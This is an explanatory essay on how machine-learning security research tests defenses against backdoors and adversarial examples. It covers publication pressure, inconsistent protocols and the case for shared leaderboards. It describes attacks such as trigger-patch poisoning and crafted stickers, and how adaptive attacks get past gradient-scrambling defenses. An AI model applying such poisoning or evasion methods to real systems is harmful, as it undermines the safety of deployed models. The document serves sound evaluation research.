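# Publication pressure, inconsistent tests and shared leaderboards in machine-learning security research

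## How defenses of machine-learning models are tested

Machine-learning security is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defenses against them. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behavior from examples. An image classifier, for instance, learns from thousands of labeled photographs to distinguish road signs, without anyone writing the rules. An attacker can tamper with the examples before training, with the training itself, or with the inputs the finished model receives. A defense is any method meant to prevent or detect such an attack, or to remove its effects. Researchers have published hundreds of defenses since 2018. Some of these researchers now argue that tests of defenses are often weak, that readers cannot compare results between papers, and that a public record of checked results would prevent much repeated work.

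Machine-learning security studies how to protect models from attack. Using models to catch malware, spam or network intrusions is a separate field, though the two share people and conferences. A July 2022 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science, included talks on both. Its report, *Security of Machine Learning* by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, includes a talk on poisoned training data a few pages after one on malware detectors that lose accuracy as malware changes. The overlap goes back to the first attacks on training data, against a system that wrote signatures for computer worms and against a spam filter. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology guide of the US standards agency NIST, dates these attacks to 2006 and 2008.

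### Two ways to misread a stop sign

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a trained model get it wrong. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The stickers looked like graffiti, but the researchers had calculated their colors and positions to fool one particular classifier. That classifier gave the attackers' chosen wrong answer, which in one attack was "Speed Limit 45", in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames shot from a moving car.

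A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model, usually through its training data, and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, used a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. They added images of stop signs with the square to the training data and labeled them as speed-limit signs. The resulting classifier averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary signs, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary photographs would have seen little difference. It labeled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the classifier labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

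The stickers worked on a model that nobody had tampered with, so the attackers had to search for a pattern that happened to fool it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker interferes with training and can pick almost any trigger, but the defender also has more chances to intervene. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review in computer security), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) survey 183 papers on backdoor defenses and sort the methods by stage. Some clean the data before training, others alter the training procedure, and the rest inspect or repair a finished model.

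### One backdoor test, step by step

Suppose a tester has 10,000 training photographs of road signs, in ten equally common classes. She picks 500 that do not show speed limits, pastes a yellow square onto each and changes the label to "speed limit". The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, is 500/10,000, or 5%. She then trains a model on all 10,000 photographs. This is a dirty-label attack. A clean-label attack, which leaves the labels correct, usually requires poisoning more images but is more realistic, because attackers often do not control the labeling.

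Then she needs two sets of test images that played no part in the training. One holds 1,000 unaltered photographs, 100 from each class. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of these that the model labels correctly. The other holds the 900 photographs that do not show speed limits, each with a yellow square added. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these that the model labels "speed limit". She leaves out the genuine speed-limit signs because there the right answer and the attacker's answer coincide. She measures both rates, applies a defense to the poisoned model and measures them again. With invented but plausible numbers, the results for two rival defenses might look like this:

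| Model | Correct, of 1,000 clean images | CA | "Speed limit", of 900 triggered images | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no defense | 920 | 92% | 873 | 97% |
| After defense A | 900 | 90% | 45 | 5% |
| After defense B | 100 | 10% | 0 | 0% |

Defense B has damaged the model so badly that it answers "stop" for every image. It gets the 100 stop signs right and everything else wrong, and the attack never succeeds because the model never answers "speed limit". B therefore ranks above A on ASR alone, while doing nothing ranks above both on CA alone. A damaged model that always answered "speed limit" would have the same 10% CA but an ASR of 100%, so damage does not always lower ASR. Both numbers are needed to tell whether a defense removed the backdoor or just ruined the model. Abad and colleagues insist on reporting both, having found many papers that report ASR without CA.

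The top row of the table matters as much as the others, because a low ASR after the defense is meaningless if the attack never worked. In the undefended runs of Abad and colleagues, an attack called Narcissus succeeded on fewer than 0.2% of triggered images of handwritten digits, so any defense tested there would have scored almost perfectly, even one that did nothing. A careful tester also applies the defense to an unpoisoned model. Defenders seldom know whether they have been attacked, so they could lose, say, ten points of accuracy by defending a model that was healthy to begin with.

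Some backdoor defenses only flag a training image or a whole model as suspicious, without repairing anything. Testers count the correct and false alarms these defenses raise, and clean accuracy (CA) and attack success rate (ASR) may not apply. This is one reason a single ranking of all backdoor defenses is awkward even in principle.

### What the tester assumes about the attacker

Defenses against adversarial examples have their own measure, robust accuracy: the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each one within a stated limit. A common limit for images is that no pixel may change by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. In symbols, a model $f$ passes on an image $x$ with correct label $y$ if

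$$f(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } D(x, x') \le \epsilon,$$

where $D$ measures how far the changed image $x'$ is from the original.

Nobody can try every permitted change to a photograph, so the tester runs an attack that searches for one that makes the model mislabel it. Suppose the model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and the attack finds such a change for 400 of those. The measured robust accuracy is 500 of 1,000, or 50%. The true figure is 50% or lower, because a better attack might have found more. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing such defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain why random trials cannot replace the search. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker does not pick inputs at random and can search for it.

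The limit on pixel changes is part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker and defender know and can do. Carlini and colleagues divide the assumptions about the attacker into goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker's goal might be to cause any error or a particular one, such as having malware classified as harmless. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the model completely, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs, with many gray-box cases between. Without a threat model, they argue, a claim that a defense works is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The threat model also limits what counts as a successful attack. If the designers promise protection only against changes up to a certain size, a larger change that fools the model may be worth knowing about, but it does not break the defense.

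Tests of backdoor defenses should specify what the defender has access to as carefully as what the attacker can do. One defense may require control of the whole training process, while another needs only the finished model. A third may need data known to be clean, or extra models trained for comparison. Because of these differences, two defenses that both reduce the attack success rate (ASR) to 5% can be useful to entirely different people.

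An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs for a particular defense, knowing how that defense works. The idea comes from Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule that designers of cryptographic systems should assume the enemy knows how the system works and keep secret only something small and replaceable, like a key. Many attacks on image classifiers, for example, use the gradient to find which small changes to the input raise the model's error fastest. Some defenses scramble the gradient, so the standard attack fails. An attacker who knows this can instead estimate which changes to make by sending inputs and watching the outputs, and may find that the model is as easy to fool as before. Carlini and colleagues regard tests that use only ready-made attacks as having "very limited utility".

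### From one test to a comparison

The tester with the road signs chose ten classes, a yellow square as the trigger, a poisoning rate of 5%, one model design, one training run and the defense's default settings. Such choices make up the evaluation protocol, which covers the data, models, attacks, settings, metrics, repetitions and computing budget. Her result of 5% for defense A applies to that protocol. It could be quite different at a poisoning rate of 1%, or with a trigger spread faintly over the whole image.

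To show that a new defense is an advance, its designers must compare it with earlier methods, called baselines. They can copy a baseline's figures from the paper that introduced it, which takes little work but is fair only if the two test protocols match. Or they can rerun the baseline under their own protocol, which takes computing time and is much easier if the earlier team released an artifact, meaning the code, data and models behind the paper. Reproducibility here means getting the published result again from the original code and data. A reproducible result can still be uninformative, because a test with a weak attack will give the same inflated score every time.

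A reference leaderboard is a public, maintained ranking whose results somebody has checked under one protocol. Later authors could cite those results, so they would not have to choose between copying results from earlier papers and re-running the experiments. Public benchmarks already exist for adversarial examples and backdoors, though they may not fully fill this role.

### The argument for a shared record

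In November 2025, Abad and colleagues argued for such a record in the name of sustainability. In this debate, the term covers both the computing time and energy that experiments consume and the field's ability to keep checking its own output while publishing so fast. Abad and colleagues' own comparison of about 15 defenses took more than 170 days of computation, counting only the runs that worked. The two aims can conflict, because if every group carefully re-ran every earlier defense, the field would know its results well but use a great deal of electricity. Copying figures from paper to paper avoids nearly all of that energy use but leaves the figures unchecked.

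Abad and colleagues argue that pressure to publish quickly makes experiments less thorough and less reproducible. Each group tests in its own way, often against simple attacks and easy baselines, so results cannot be compared across papers. Because nobody can rely on the published numbers, groups waste computing on repeating experiments that others have already done. They argue that a shared record of verified results would make this repetition unnecessary. They also blame the lack of clear guidelines, which would leave even a researcher with enough time unsure what a complete test involves.

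Others made parts of this argument before Abad and colleagues did. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Antonio Emanuele Cinà and Maura Pintor blamed "publish or perish" for research that, in their view, favored quantity over quality. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that the lack of reliable benchmarks makes results in the field "routinely incomparable", but they did not connect this to publication pressure. Abad and colleagues added the connection from publication pressure through to the wasted computing and the remedy.

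Abad and colleagues make their mildest proposal in the paper's formal recommendation 11: "Define standardized evaluation protocols to improve the efficiency and sustainability of defense evaluation." In the discussion leading up to it, they call for standardized baselines that would serve as reference leaderboards. In an appendix, they go further and propose a public list of baseline results that every new paper would have to report. They concede there that the list would need the community's agreement and extra work from whoever runs the experiments and keeps it up to date.

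## Whether pressure to publish weakens evaluations

The claim that pressure to publish leads to weak tests is the first step in this argument and has the least evidence. Abad and colleagues make it in a single sentence, which attributes the growing number of defenses to "broader pressure to publish rapidly". Their spreadsheet of 183 papers records each paper's datasets, attacks, baselines, metrics and assumptions about what the defender knows. It has no columns for deadlines, the authors' career stage or how much they published that year, so nobody can use it to check whether hurried authors test less.

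Two earlier statements of the claim, both from the 2022 Dagstuhl seminar, rest mainly on experience. In the seminar report by Biggio and colleagues, Cinà and Pintor blame "publish or perish" only "partly" and describe two kinds of weak work. Some attacks on training data depend on unrealistic assumptions or do not scale to real products, and some defenses against adversarial examples looked robust only because the attack used to test them had malfunctioned. Researchers could make either mistake without pressure to publish.

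Giovanni Apruzzese, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Liechtenstein, put more of the blame on reviewers. In what he called a "very informal" talk, he said that top security conferences had rejected one of his papers four times, each time partly because reviewers found details about the datasets missing. The details were in the appendix, "which apparently no reviewer read". He said that top conferences had meanwhile accepted papers with very little information about their data, because the datasets were standard and everybody felt they knew them. If he is right, authors who want a quick acceptance have a reason to test on familiar data, even if it is flawed. One researcher's rejections are weak evidence, but somebody could test the suggestion by comparing acceptance rates for submissions with familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

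### How a deadline could weaken a test

None of these critics fully explains how pressure to publish weakens evaluations, but their complaints fit together. For example, a team with a new backdoor defense might have three weeks until a conference deadline. Reviewers will expect the new method to beat earlier ones, so the team tunes its own method carefully but runs the baselines with the settings that came with their code. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) call this "baseline nerfing" in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, which describes 44 practices that can undermine reported results. A team can also pick weak competitors or easy benchmarks, or train with many random seeds and report only the best result. In one of the paper's examples, choosing the best of 10,000 seeds produced a spurious gain of 1.82% on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

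Leech and colleagues attribute such practices partly to the fact that the researchers who design a method also run the comparison that makes it publishable. They think baselines can plausibly be under-tuned by accident. They do not estimate how common the practices are in general, but they quote a rate from research on solving the equations of physics, where 79% of papers claiming that machine learning beat standard numerical methods had used a weak baseline. They give no comparable figure for security.

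The team must also decide whether to design an adaptive attack against its own defense. Let $a$ be the paper's chance of acceptance without this test, and $b$ its chance if the defense survives the test. Let $q$ be the probability that the attack breaks the defense, in which case there is no paper. The test improves the team's prospects only if

$$(1-q)\,b > a.$$

If $a$ is 25%, roughly the overall acceptance rate at a large AI conference, and the defense has an even chance of surviving, then $b$ has to exceed 50%. Reviewers would have to more than double the paper's chances because of the extra test, and the weeks of work it takes raise that threshold further. But if reviewers rejected every defense paper that lacked an adaptive attack, $a$ would be zero, and the teams keenest to publish would have the strongest reason to run one. Pressure to publish can therefore discourage or encourage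 the test, depending on what reviewers require. They evidently do not require this test, because only about 58% of the papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed consider an adaptive attacker.

### Crowded conferences and a subfield that stopped growing

Inexperienced or exhausted reviewers can demand little of authors. Submissions to the main track of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The conference found 20,518 reviewers, so at four reviews per paper, each would have had to write about four. The chairs seem to worry more about experience than about numbers. They had to recruit many first-time area chairs, who oversee reviewers and recommend decisions. They also noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors,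 then stayed silent or critical in private. In 11 cases, the chairs reversed decisions because a co-author had been grossly negligent in reviewing other people's work.

Submissions to ICML, a conference of similar standing, roughly doubled in a year. Paper Copilot's *ICML statistics*, an unofficial tracker, lists 12,107 for 2025, and the conference's own fact sheet (ICML, 2026) lists 24,661 for 2026. Su and Su, the conference's integrity chairs, write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of good reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions.

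None of this proves that standards fell. The chairs of NeurIPS believe that their decisions matched those of earlier years. They accepted 24.5% of submissions, about the usual share, and area chairs sometimes caught serious faults that reviewers had missed. Still, the load at AI conferences matters for backdoor defenses. Abad and colleagues' breakdown by conference covers 181 papers, of which 133 appeared at five AI conferences and 48 at four security conferences. Adding up its rows gives the yearly totals:

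| Year | Backdoor-defense papers, nine conferences | Without NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 0 |
| 2019 | 3 | 2 |
| 2020 | 3 | 3 |
| 2021 | 15 | 11 |
| 2022 | 24 | 14 |
| 2023 | 51 | 34 |
| 2024 | 48 | 36 |
| 2025 | incomplete | 36 |

The yearly number of backdoor defenses had stopped growing by 2024. Abad and colleagues did their count before NeurIPS 2025 took place, so their 2025 figure omits it, but the other eight conferences show no increase either. Their phrase "the growing number of backdoor defenses" fits the years up to 2023. Even the steep rise before then has an ordinary explanation, since the first backdoor attacks date from 2017 and a new problem attracts researchers.

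The number of accepted papers is a poor measure of publication pressure. If twice as many teams had submitted backdoor defenses in 2024 and reviewers had rejected the extra ones, the table would look the same. Not every part of the tests got worse as the number of papers grew. Over the years, more papers discussed how the defense affects a model that has no backdoor, though Abad and colleagues found much of this information vague.

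### Whether the field rewards attacks more than defenses

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) finds 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 attacks for every defense, among the works cited by 16 reviews of AI security and privacy. If conferences gave easy credit for any plausible defense, one might expect more defenses than attacks. Zhang classified each work by its main contribution, usually judging from the title and the review's description, and from the abstract in doubtful cases. The counts exclude duplicates, benchmarks, surveys and papers with no clear leaning.

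The balance varies enormously by subject, as nine of the 16 reviews show:

| Subject of the review | Attack papers | Defense papers | Attacks per defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box attacks | 172 | 5 | 34.4 |
| Inferring private data from a model | 45 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Detecting whether a text was in a language model's training data | 43 | 8 | 5.4 |
| Copying a neural network by measuring its hardware | 70 | 16 | 4.4 |
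| Speech and speaker recognition | 39 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Reconstructing data from models trained across many devices | 50 | 28 | 1.8 |
| Copying models stored on users' devices | 30 | 26 | 1.2 |
| Filters against misuse of language models | 35 | 58 | 0.6 |
| Defenses with mathematical guarantees | 19 | 162 | 0.1 |

The overall ratio of attack papers to defense papers depends heavily on which reviews are included, because a review of attacks naturally cites attack papers. Before duplicates are removed, the 16 bibliographies contain 787 attack papers and 563 defense papers, a ratio of 1.40. Leaving out the review of black-box attacks would lower the ratio to 1.10, and leaving out the review of mathematical guarantees would raise it to 1.92. Zhang also counted papers in 21 other surveys. The 15 for which a ratio could be calculated averaged 2.15, with a range of 0.3 to 5.1. Zhang concedes that such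 counts reflect how surveys portray the field, not everything it publishes. None of the 37 reviews and surveys is devoted to backdoors.

Comparing conferences is more useful for studying pressure. Among the cited papers, security venues published 189 attacks and 90 defenses, while AI venues published 332 attacks and 297 defenses. At NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, defenses slightly outnumbered attacks. Perhaps reviewers in the two communities reward different things, which would fit the idea that authors adapt to what gets accepted. But authors also choose where to submit, and the counts cannot separate these two effects.

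Zhang argues that reviewers judge defenses more strictly than attacks because an attack paper needs only one success, perhaps against one version of one model, whereas a defense has to hold up across many models, datasets and attackers. Abad and colleagues, however, complain that defenses get into top conferences after lenient tests. Both could be right if reviewers expect broad claims from a defense but seldom check them thoroughly. That expectation would then give authors an incentive to run tests that their defense is sure to pass.

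Zhang takes seriously the objection that a young field has to learn how systems fail before it can protect them, but replies that the gap widened between 2017 and 2022, when an early surplus of attacks should have been shrinking. Another objection is that useful defenses exist but stay inside companies, or need engineering work that no academic paper would contain. Zhang accepts this for some areas but argues that the field still needs defenses that outsiders can examine. Despite the title, Zhang proposes no particular incentive and leaves its design as an open question. Rewarding defense papers without changing how authors test them would probably produce more of the papers that Abad and colleagues criticize.

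### The same flaws in 2010 and 2015

An older part of computer security, outside machine learning, has better data on whether tests get worse as the number of papers grows. *Benchmarking Crimes* (van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues, 2018) examined 50 papers on defenses for ordinary software, such as protection against memory errors. These were all such papers with performance measurements from four leading security conferences in 2010 and 2015. Two readers independently checked each paper for 22 flaws, mostly in measuring how much a defense slows software down, and they seldom disagreed.

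Only one of the 50 papers had no flaws, and the average paper had five. The most common flaw, found in 80% of papers, was not indicating how much the measurements might vary by chance. Of the papers that could have used a full set of standard tests, 69% left some out without proper justification or did not make clear which they used.

The number of papers in the sample rose from 16 in 2010 to 34 in 2015, but the rate of flaws stayed at 30%. The readers found a flaw, or too little information to rule one out, in 77 of the 255 checks that applied in 2010 and in 179 of 596 in 2015. If more papers meant more haste, and haste meant worse tests, the rate should have gone up. This is only modest evidence against the claim, because it compares just two years and popular topics had changed in between. Pressure may also have been just as high in 2010, and nobody measured it in either year.

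Members of conference committees told van der Kouwe and colleagues informally that pressure to publish leads authors to cut corners, for example to get a slowdown below an arbitrary limit such as 5%. The team declined to name a cause. It found no evidence of deliberate cheating and noted that many of the flaws, such as missing software version numbers, would take almost no time to fix.

The standard tests that authors skipped would probably have shown larger slowdowns, so the omissions made their defenses look better. But some authors also averaged their results with the wrong formula, and van der Kouwe and colleagues could redo the calculation for eight papers. In four of them, the mistake made hardly any difference. In the other four, it made the authors' own defense look slower than it was, in one case by more than a factor of two. An author trying to impress reviewers would not do that,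 so the averaging mistakes look like ignorance.

Competition can also favor flawed papers. Van der Kouwe and colleagues note that a flaw may help a paper get accepted if it improves the results and escapes the reviewers. Published papers would then contain more flaws than submitted ones, even if every author were as careful as before.

### Guidelines, skill and computing

Abad and colleagues offer a second explanation, the lack of clear guidelines. That may well apply to backdoors, but written advice does not seem to accomplish much by itself. Carlini and colleagues published a detailed guide for adversarial examples in 2019, and three years later Cinà and Pintor said that researchers struggled to apply such advice systematically because they lacked automatic tools for testing and debugging. Similarly, in software security, Gernot Heiser, one of the researchers behind the 2018 survey, put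 a list of benchmarking flaws on the web in 2010, and the survey found the flaws just as common five years later.

Adaptive attacks are also hard to design, because they take a talent for breaking systems, which people who are good at building defenses may lack. When a team fails to break its own defense, it cannot easily tell whether the defense is strong or the attack is poor. More time would help, but a team with permanent jobs and no deadline could still misjudge its defense.

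Computing limits are easier to document. Abad and colleagues used the full annual allowance of two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Their ImageNet runs often hit time limits of 10 or 24 hours, and some failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. They write that a detailed comparison of all the published attacks and defenses is impossible, "if for no other reason than computational constraints". A small laboratory would run out of computing time much sooner, which is reason enough to test on small images. However, computing limits do not explain why so many papers omit clean accuracy, since measuring it takes only one pass over the test images.

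The effects of limited computing power and deadlines are hard to separate in practice. The computation in Abad and colleagues' study would take 170 days on one graphics processor but less than a week on 30. A team with one processor and a deadline in three weeks has to cut something, and blaming only the deadline or only the budget would be arbitrary.

### A study that could show cause

All of this evidence is correlational or anecdotal. To show cause, someone would have to vary only the pressure. A conference could invite teams to submit a defense and a plan for testing it before they run the main experiments. It would pick half the teams at random and accept or reject their papers on the plan alone, so they would not need to beat the baselines. The other half would go through ordinary review. Outside testers who didn't know which group a paper came from would rerun every defense under one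 protocol and with new adaptive attacks. If needing to beat the baselines weakens tests, the gap between the published and rerun results should be wider in the group that went through ordinary review. Giving a random half of each group three extra months would separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of needing to beat the baselines.

The trial would have to be large. If less pressure raised the share of papers with an adaptive attack from 58% to 78%, the organizers would need about 85 papers in each group, or 170 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than three years of backdoor-defense papers from all nine conferences, at roughly 50 a year, so the trial would also have to include other kinds of defense.

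A cheaper study could use a change that a conference makes anyway, such as moving from one deadline a year to several. Researchers could compare that conference's defense papers before and after the change with those of conferences that kept a single deadline. They would also need to read rejected submissions, which ICLR makes public, because accepted papers alone cannot show whether authors changed how they work or reviewers changed what they accept.

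## How test settings differ between papers

The next step in the argument, that results from different papers cannot be compared, is easier to check than the effect of publication pressure, since papers usually state at least their main settings. Two invented papers, each introducing a backdoor defense, illustrate the problem:

| Choice or result | Invented paper X | Invented paper Y |
|---|---|---|
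| Dataset | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| Model | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 |
| Attack | BadNets, a visible patch | WaNet, a slight warping of the image |
| Poisoning rate | 1% | 5% |
| What the defender has | The finished model and some clean images | Control of the whole training process |
| Training runs | 1 | 10 |
| ASR before and after defense | 98%, then 3% | 90%, then 12% |
| CA before and after defense | 93%, then 89% | 70%, then 69% |

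CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of 60,000 tiny color photographs each, sorted into 10 and 100 classes. ResNet-18 and VGG-19 are neural network designs.

In their own tests, defense X leaves a lower attack success rate (ASR) and defense Y reduces clean accuracy (CA) less. But nobody has run either defense in the other's test. If X's ASR were 40% in Y's test and Y's were 1% in X's test, Y would block more attacks in both. If those figures were 6% and 9%, X would block more in both. The published numbers fit either case. Comparing each ASR with the rate without the defense wouldn't help, because one backdoor may be harder to remove than the other.

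In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues examined four attacks on training data and found that no two of the original papers had used the same setup. When Wu, Chen and colleagues introduced the benchmark *BackdoorBench* in 2022, they partly blamed "diverse settings" for incomplete evaluations.

### Two surveys of real papers

Abad and colleagues searched for backdoor-defense papers from 2018 to 2025 at nine leading conferences, four in security (S&P, USENIX Security, NDSS and CCS) and five in AI (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, CVPR and AAAI). They found 181 papers and added two from elsewhere, STRIP and Fine-Pruning, because many of the others used them as baselines. They otherwise left out journals and other conferences, where tests may be better or worse. They filled in a spreadsheet by hand and do not mention a second reader checking the entries.

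Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, describe a more careful procedure. They started with all 1,549 papers that the same four security conferences published from 2019 to 2021, and kept the 88 that proposed attacks on machine-learning systems or defenses against those attacks. Two of the researchers independently answered 12 questions about each paper, then met to settle their differences. Their survey covers every kind of attack, and only 24 of the papers focus on defense.

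The two surveys have at most six papers in common, because Abad and colleagues list only six backdoor defenses from those four conferences in those three years, so any agreement between the surveys does not come just from counting the same papers twice. In both, researchers test mostly on images. In the survey by Apruzzese and colleagues, 63% of papers used image data, 89% considered only neural networks and just 20% experimented on a system in real use.

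### Data, models and training settings

The dataset affects both the difficulty of the task and the meaning of the scores. A model that guesses at random has a clean accuracy (CA) of about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Its attack success rate (ASR) is also about 10% or 1%, so an ASR of 10% could mean that the backdoor is gone on CIFAR-10 but still active on CIFAR-100. The number of classes can also affect how much computation a defense needs. A defense that searches for a possible trigger in each class must do 10 searches on CIFAR-10 but 1,000 on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes.

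According to Abad and colleagues, about 20% of the papers use ImageNet-1K, while 73% use CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small gray images of handwritten digits. In the introduction, they write that over 73% of defenses "are evaluated on" MNIST or CIFAR-10, but in the conclusion they write that 73% "evaluate only on" them, which would be much worse.

Other data from Abad and colleagues support the introduction. They report that most defenses are tested on three datasets. If 73% of papers used only MNIST, CIFAR-10 or both, at most 27% could use three or more datasets, so three could not be the majority. It could not even be the most common number, because at least half of the 73%, or 36.5% of all papers, would use the same number, either one or two. Many papers must therefore combine MNIST or CIFAR-10 with other datasets, though usually not ImageNet-1K.

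Most papers test one to three types of model, typically from the ResNet family. A defense may rely on some feature of that design and could then fail on another. Attacks can depend on the model just as much. Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt the original test of each of the four attacks they studied, then changed one setting at a time. One backdoor attack succeeded in 69% of trials on the model its designers had used, an unusual variant of an old network, but in as few as 18% on the far more common ResNet-18.

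Training details can affect results as much as the choice of model. Many practitioners randomly flip and crop training images so that a model learns to recognize objects in any position. None of the four rebuilt tests included this step. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added it, one attack's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and another's from 88% to 19%. A defense tested with flipping and cropping could therefore get credit for protection that ordinary training already provides.

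Test settings can also make an attack look stronger than it is. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) compares the settings of 15 backdoor attacks on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. In one attack, A3FL, the honest devices' learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame held the rate constant, the backdoor worked about 42% less well after the attack ended, though accuracy on ordinary images also fell by up to 9.7%.

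Lachnit and Karame conclude that some attacks are weaker than they look and that at least two defenses, FoolsGold and Bulyan, work better than researchers commonly report. Careless settings had made these defenses look worse. Readers could not always have spotted the problem, because the settings in a paper sometimes differed from those in its code. In such cases, Lachnit and Karame used the settings in the code.

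### Attacks and poisoning rates

The two most common attacks in the 183 papers, BadNets and Blended, both date from 2017. Blended lays a faint second image over the whole picture. Abad and colleagues date the newest of the five most popular attacks to 2021, the same year as the newest of the five most popular baselines. They also find that most papers use visible triggers and the less realistic dirty-label attacks. Only nine of the 183 papers report any measure of how well the attack is hidden.

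These favorites are old partly because the count covers eight years, and a paper from 2019 could not have used an attack from 2022. But about three-quarters of the papers came out in 2023 or later, so a newer attack could have reached the top five if most of them had used it. Counting only papers from the last two years would show more clearly how far the tests lag behind new attacks.

Even the name of an attack does not fully describe it. Schwarzschild and colleagues studied two backdoor attacks that originally used square patches 3 and 8 pixels wide, so one patch had about seven times the area of the other. They found that larger patches worked much better and concluded that backdoor attacks can be compared fairly only when their patches are the same size. Separate teams may also write different code for an attack they call by the same name.

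Papers test at different poisoning rates. The survey's most common values are 1% and 5%, but about 5% of papers go as low as 0.5% and 10% go as high as 20%. Abad and colleagues think the low rates favor defenses, since an attacker with few poisoned images usually plants a weaker backdoor. But low rates could hurt some defenses. For example, one that looks for clusters of odd training images may find 500 more easily than 25.

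Tests that use the same percentage are still not comparable if their training sets differ in size, since one percent is 25 images in a set of 2,500 but 500 images in a set of 50,000. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the rate at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed a lot, with no consistent trend. The curves for two attacks crossed, so which attack looked stronger depended on the size of the training set.

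Some attacks also can't be tested at every poisoning rate. In the clean-label attack Narcissus, the attacker poisons only images that already belong to the target class. Each class makes up 1% of the training data in CIFAR-100, so the attacker can poison at most 1% of it. On ImageNet-1K, the limit is roughly 0.1%. A comparison of all attacks at a poisoning rate of 5% on either dataset would have to leave Narcissus out.

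### What the attacker and the defender know

An attacker who knows the training data can plan more precisely than one who has to guess, so a defense may look strong only because the paper assumed an attacker who knew little. The amount of clean data available to the defender also matters. A defender with thousands of clean images can retrain a suspicious model and perhaps weaken the backdoor, but retraining with only 50 may ruin the model. Nearly 60% of the defenses in the survey by Abad and colleagues work on a finished model, and 33% intervene during training.

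Papers use labels such as "white-box" and "gray-box" inconsistently to describe what the attacker knows, so readers can't rely on the labels alone to compare test settings. Apruzzese and colleagues found that a "white-box" attacker knows the training data in a 2019 paper by Co and colleagues but not in a 2020 paper by Shan and colleagues. Hui and colleagues (2021) described almost the same attacker as Shan and colleagues but called it "gray-box".

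Apruzzese and colleagues therefore replaced the labels with four questions about the weakest attacker in each paper. They asked how much this attacker knows about the model's inner workings (three answers), whether the attacker knows what kind of data the model takes (two), what output the attacker sees (four) and how much access the attacker has to the training data (six). That allows 3 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 144 threat models, more than the number of papers. The team refused to calculate trends from the answers because "every paper ultimately considers a different scenario". This slightly exaggerates the differences, because several papers in their table have the same four answers.

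Test settings vary just as widely in federated learning. The 15 attacks that Lachnit and Karame compared involve 10 to 1,000 devices. Some attackers take part in a single round of training and others in every round. Where the attacker controls a fixed share of the devices, that share ranges from 1% to 30%.

Abad and colleagues also contradict themselves about adaptive attackers, who know which defense they face. They write in their introduction that defenses are "almost never" tested against such attackers, but by their own count, about 58% of papers consider one. The detailed count deserves more trust than the introduction, but it doesn't distinguish weak adaptive attacks from strong ones.

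### Baselines, metrics and repetitions

Papers typically compare a new defense with five or six baselines, though a few use none. Since the baselines differ between papers, "better than all baselines" can describe methods of very different quality. STRIP and Fine-Pruning, the second and third most popular baselines, date from 2019 and 2018. A 2025 defense that beats both may still be worse than one from 2023.

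The metrics differ between the two research communities, as these approximate shares from Abad and colleagues show:

| Share of papers that | AI conferences | Security conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Report ASR | 65% | 80% |
| Report CA | 48% | 39% |
| Consider an adaptive attacker | 55% | 67% |

Papers at security conferences are more likely to report ASR and to consider an adaptive attacker, but less likely to report CA. At most 39% of them report both measures. Leaving one out is not always a fault, because the two measures may not apply to defenses that only flag suspicious images or models. Finding the real rate of omissions would require counting only the papers to which both measures apply.

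Only about 5% of papers report running time, though it matters when comparing methods. A method that takes ten hours may be useless to someone who has to check a hundred models a day, even if it removes every backdoor. A team that allows more computing than another can also search longer for triggers or try more settings. Abad and colleagues recommend timing the same job with and without the defense on identical hardware.

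The way effort is measured can even reverse a ranking, as in a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analyzed. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven machine-learning detectors would miss them, and judges broke ties in favor of whoever had sent the fewest queries to the detectors. The winners, a team of two, needed 320 queries, and the third-placed contestant, working alone, needed 608. But the solo contestant finished on day 12 and the winners on day 42, so ranking the two by days would have reversed their order.

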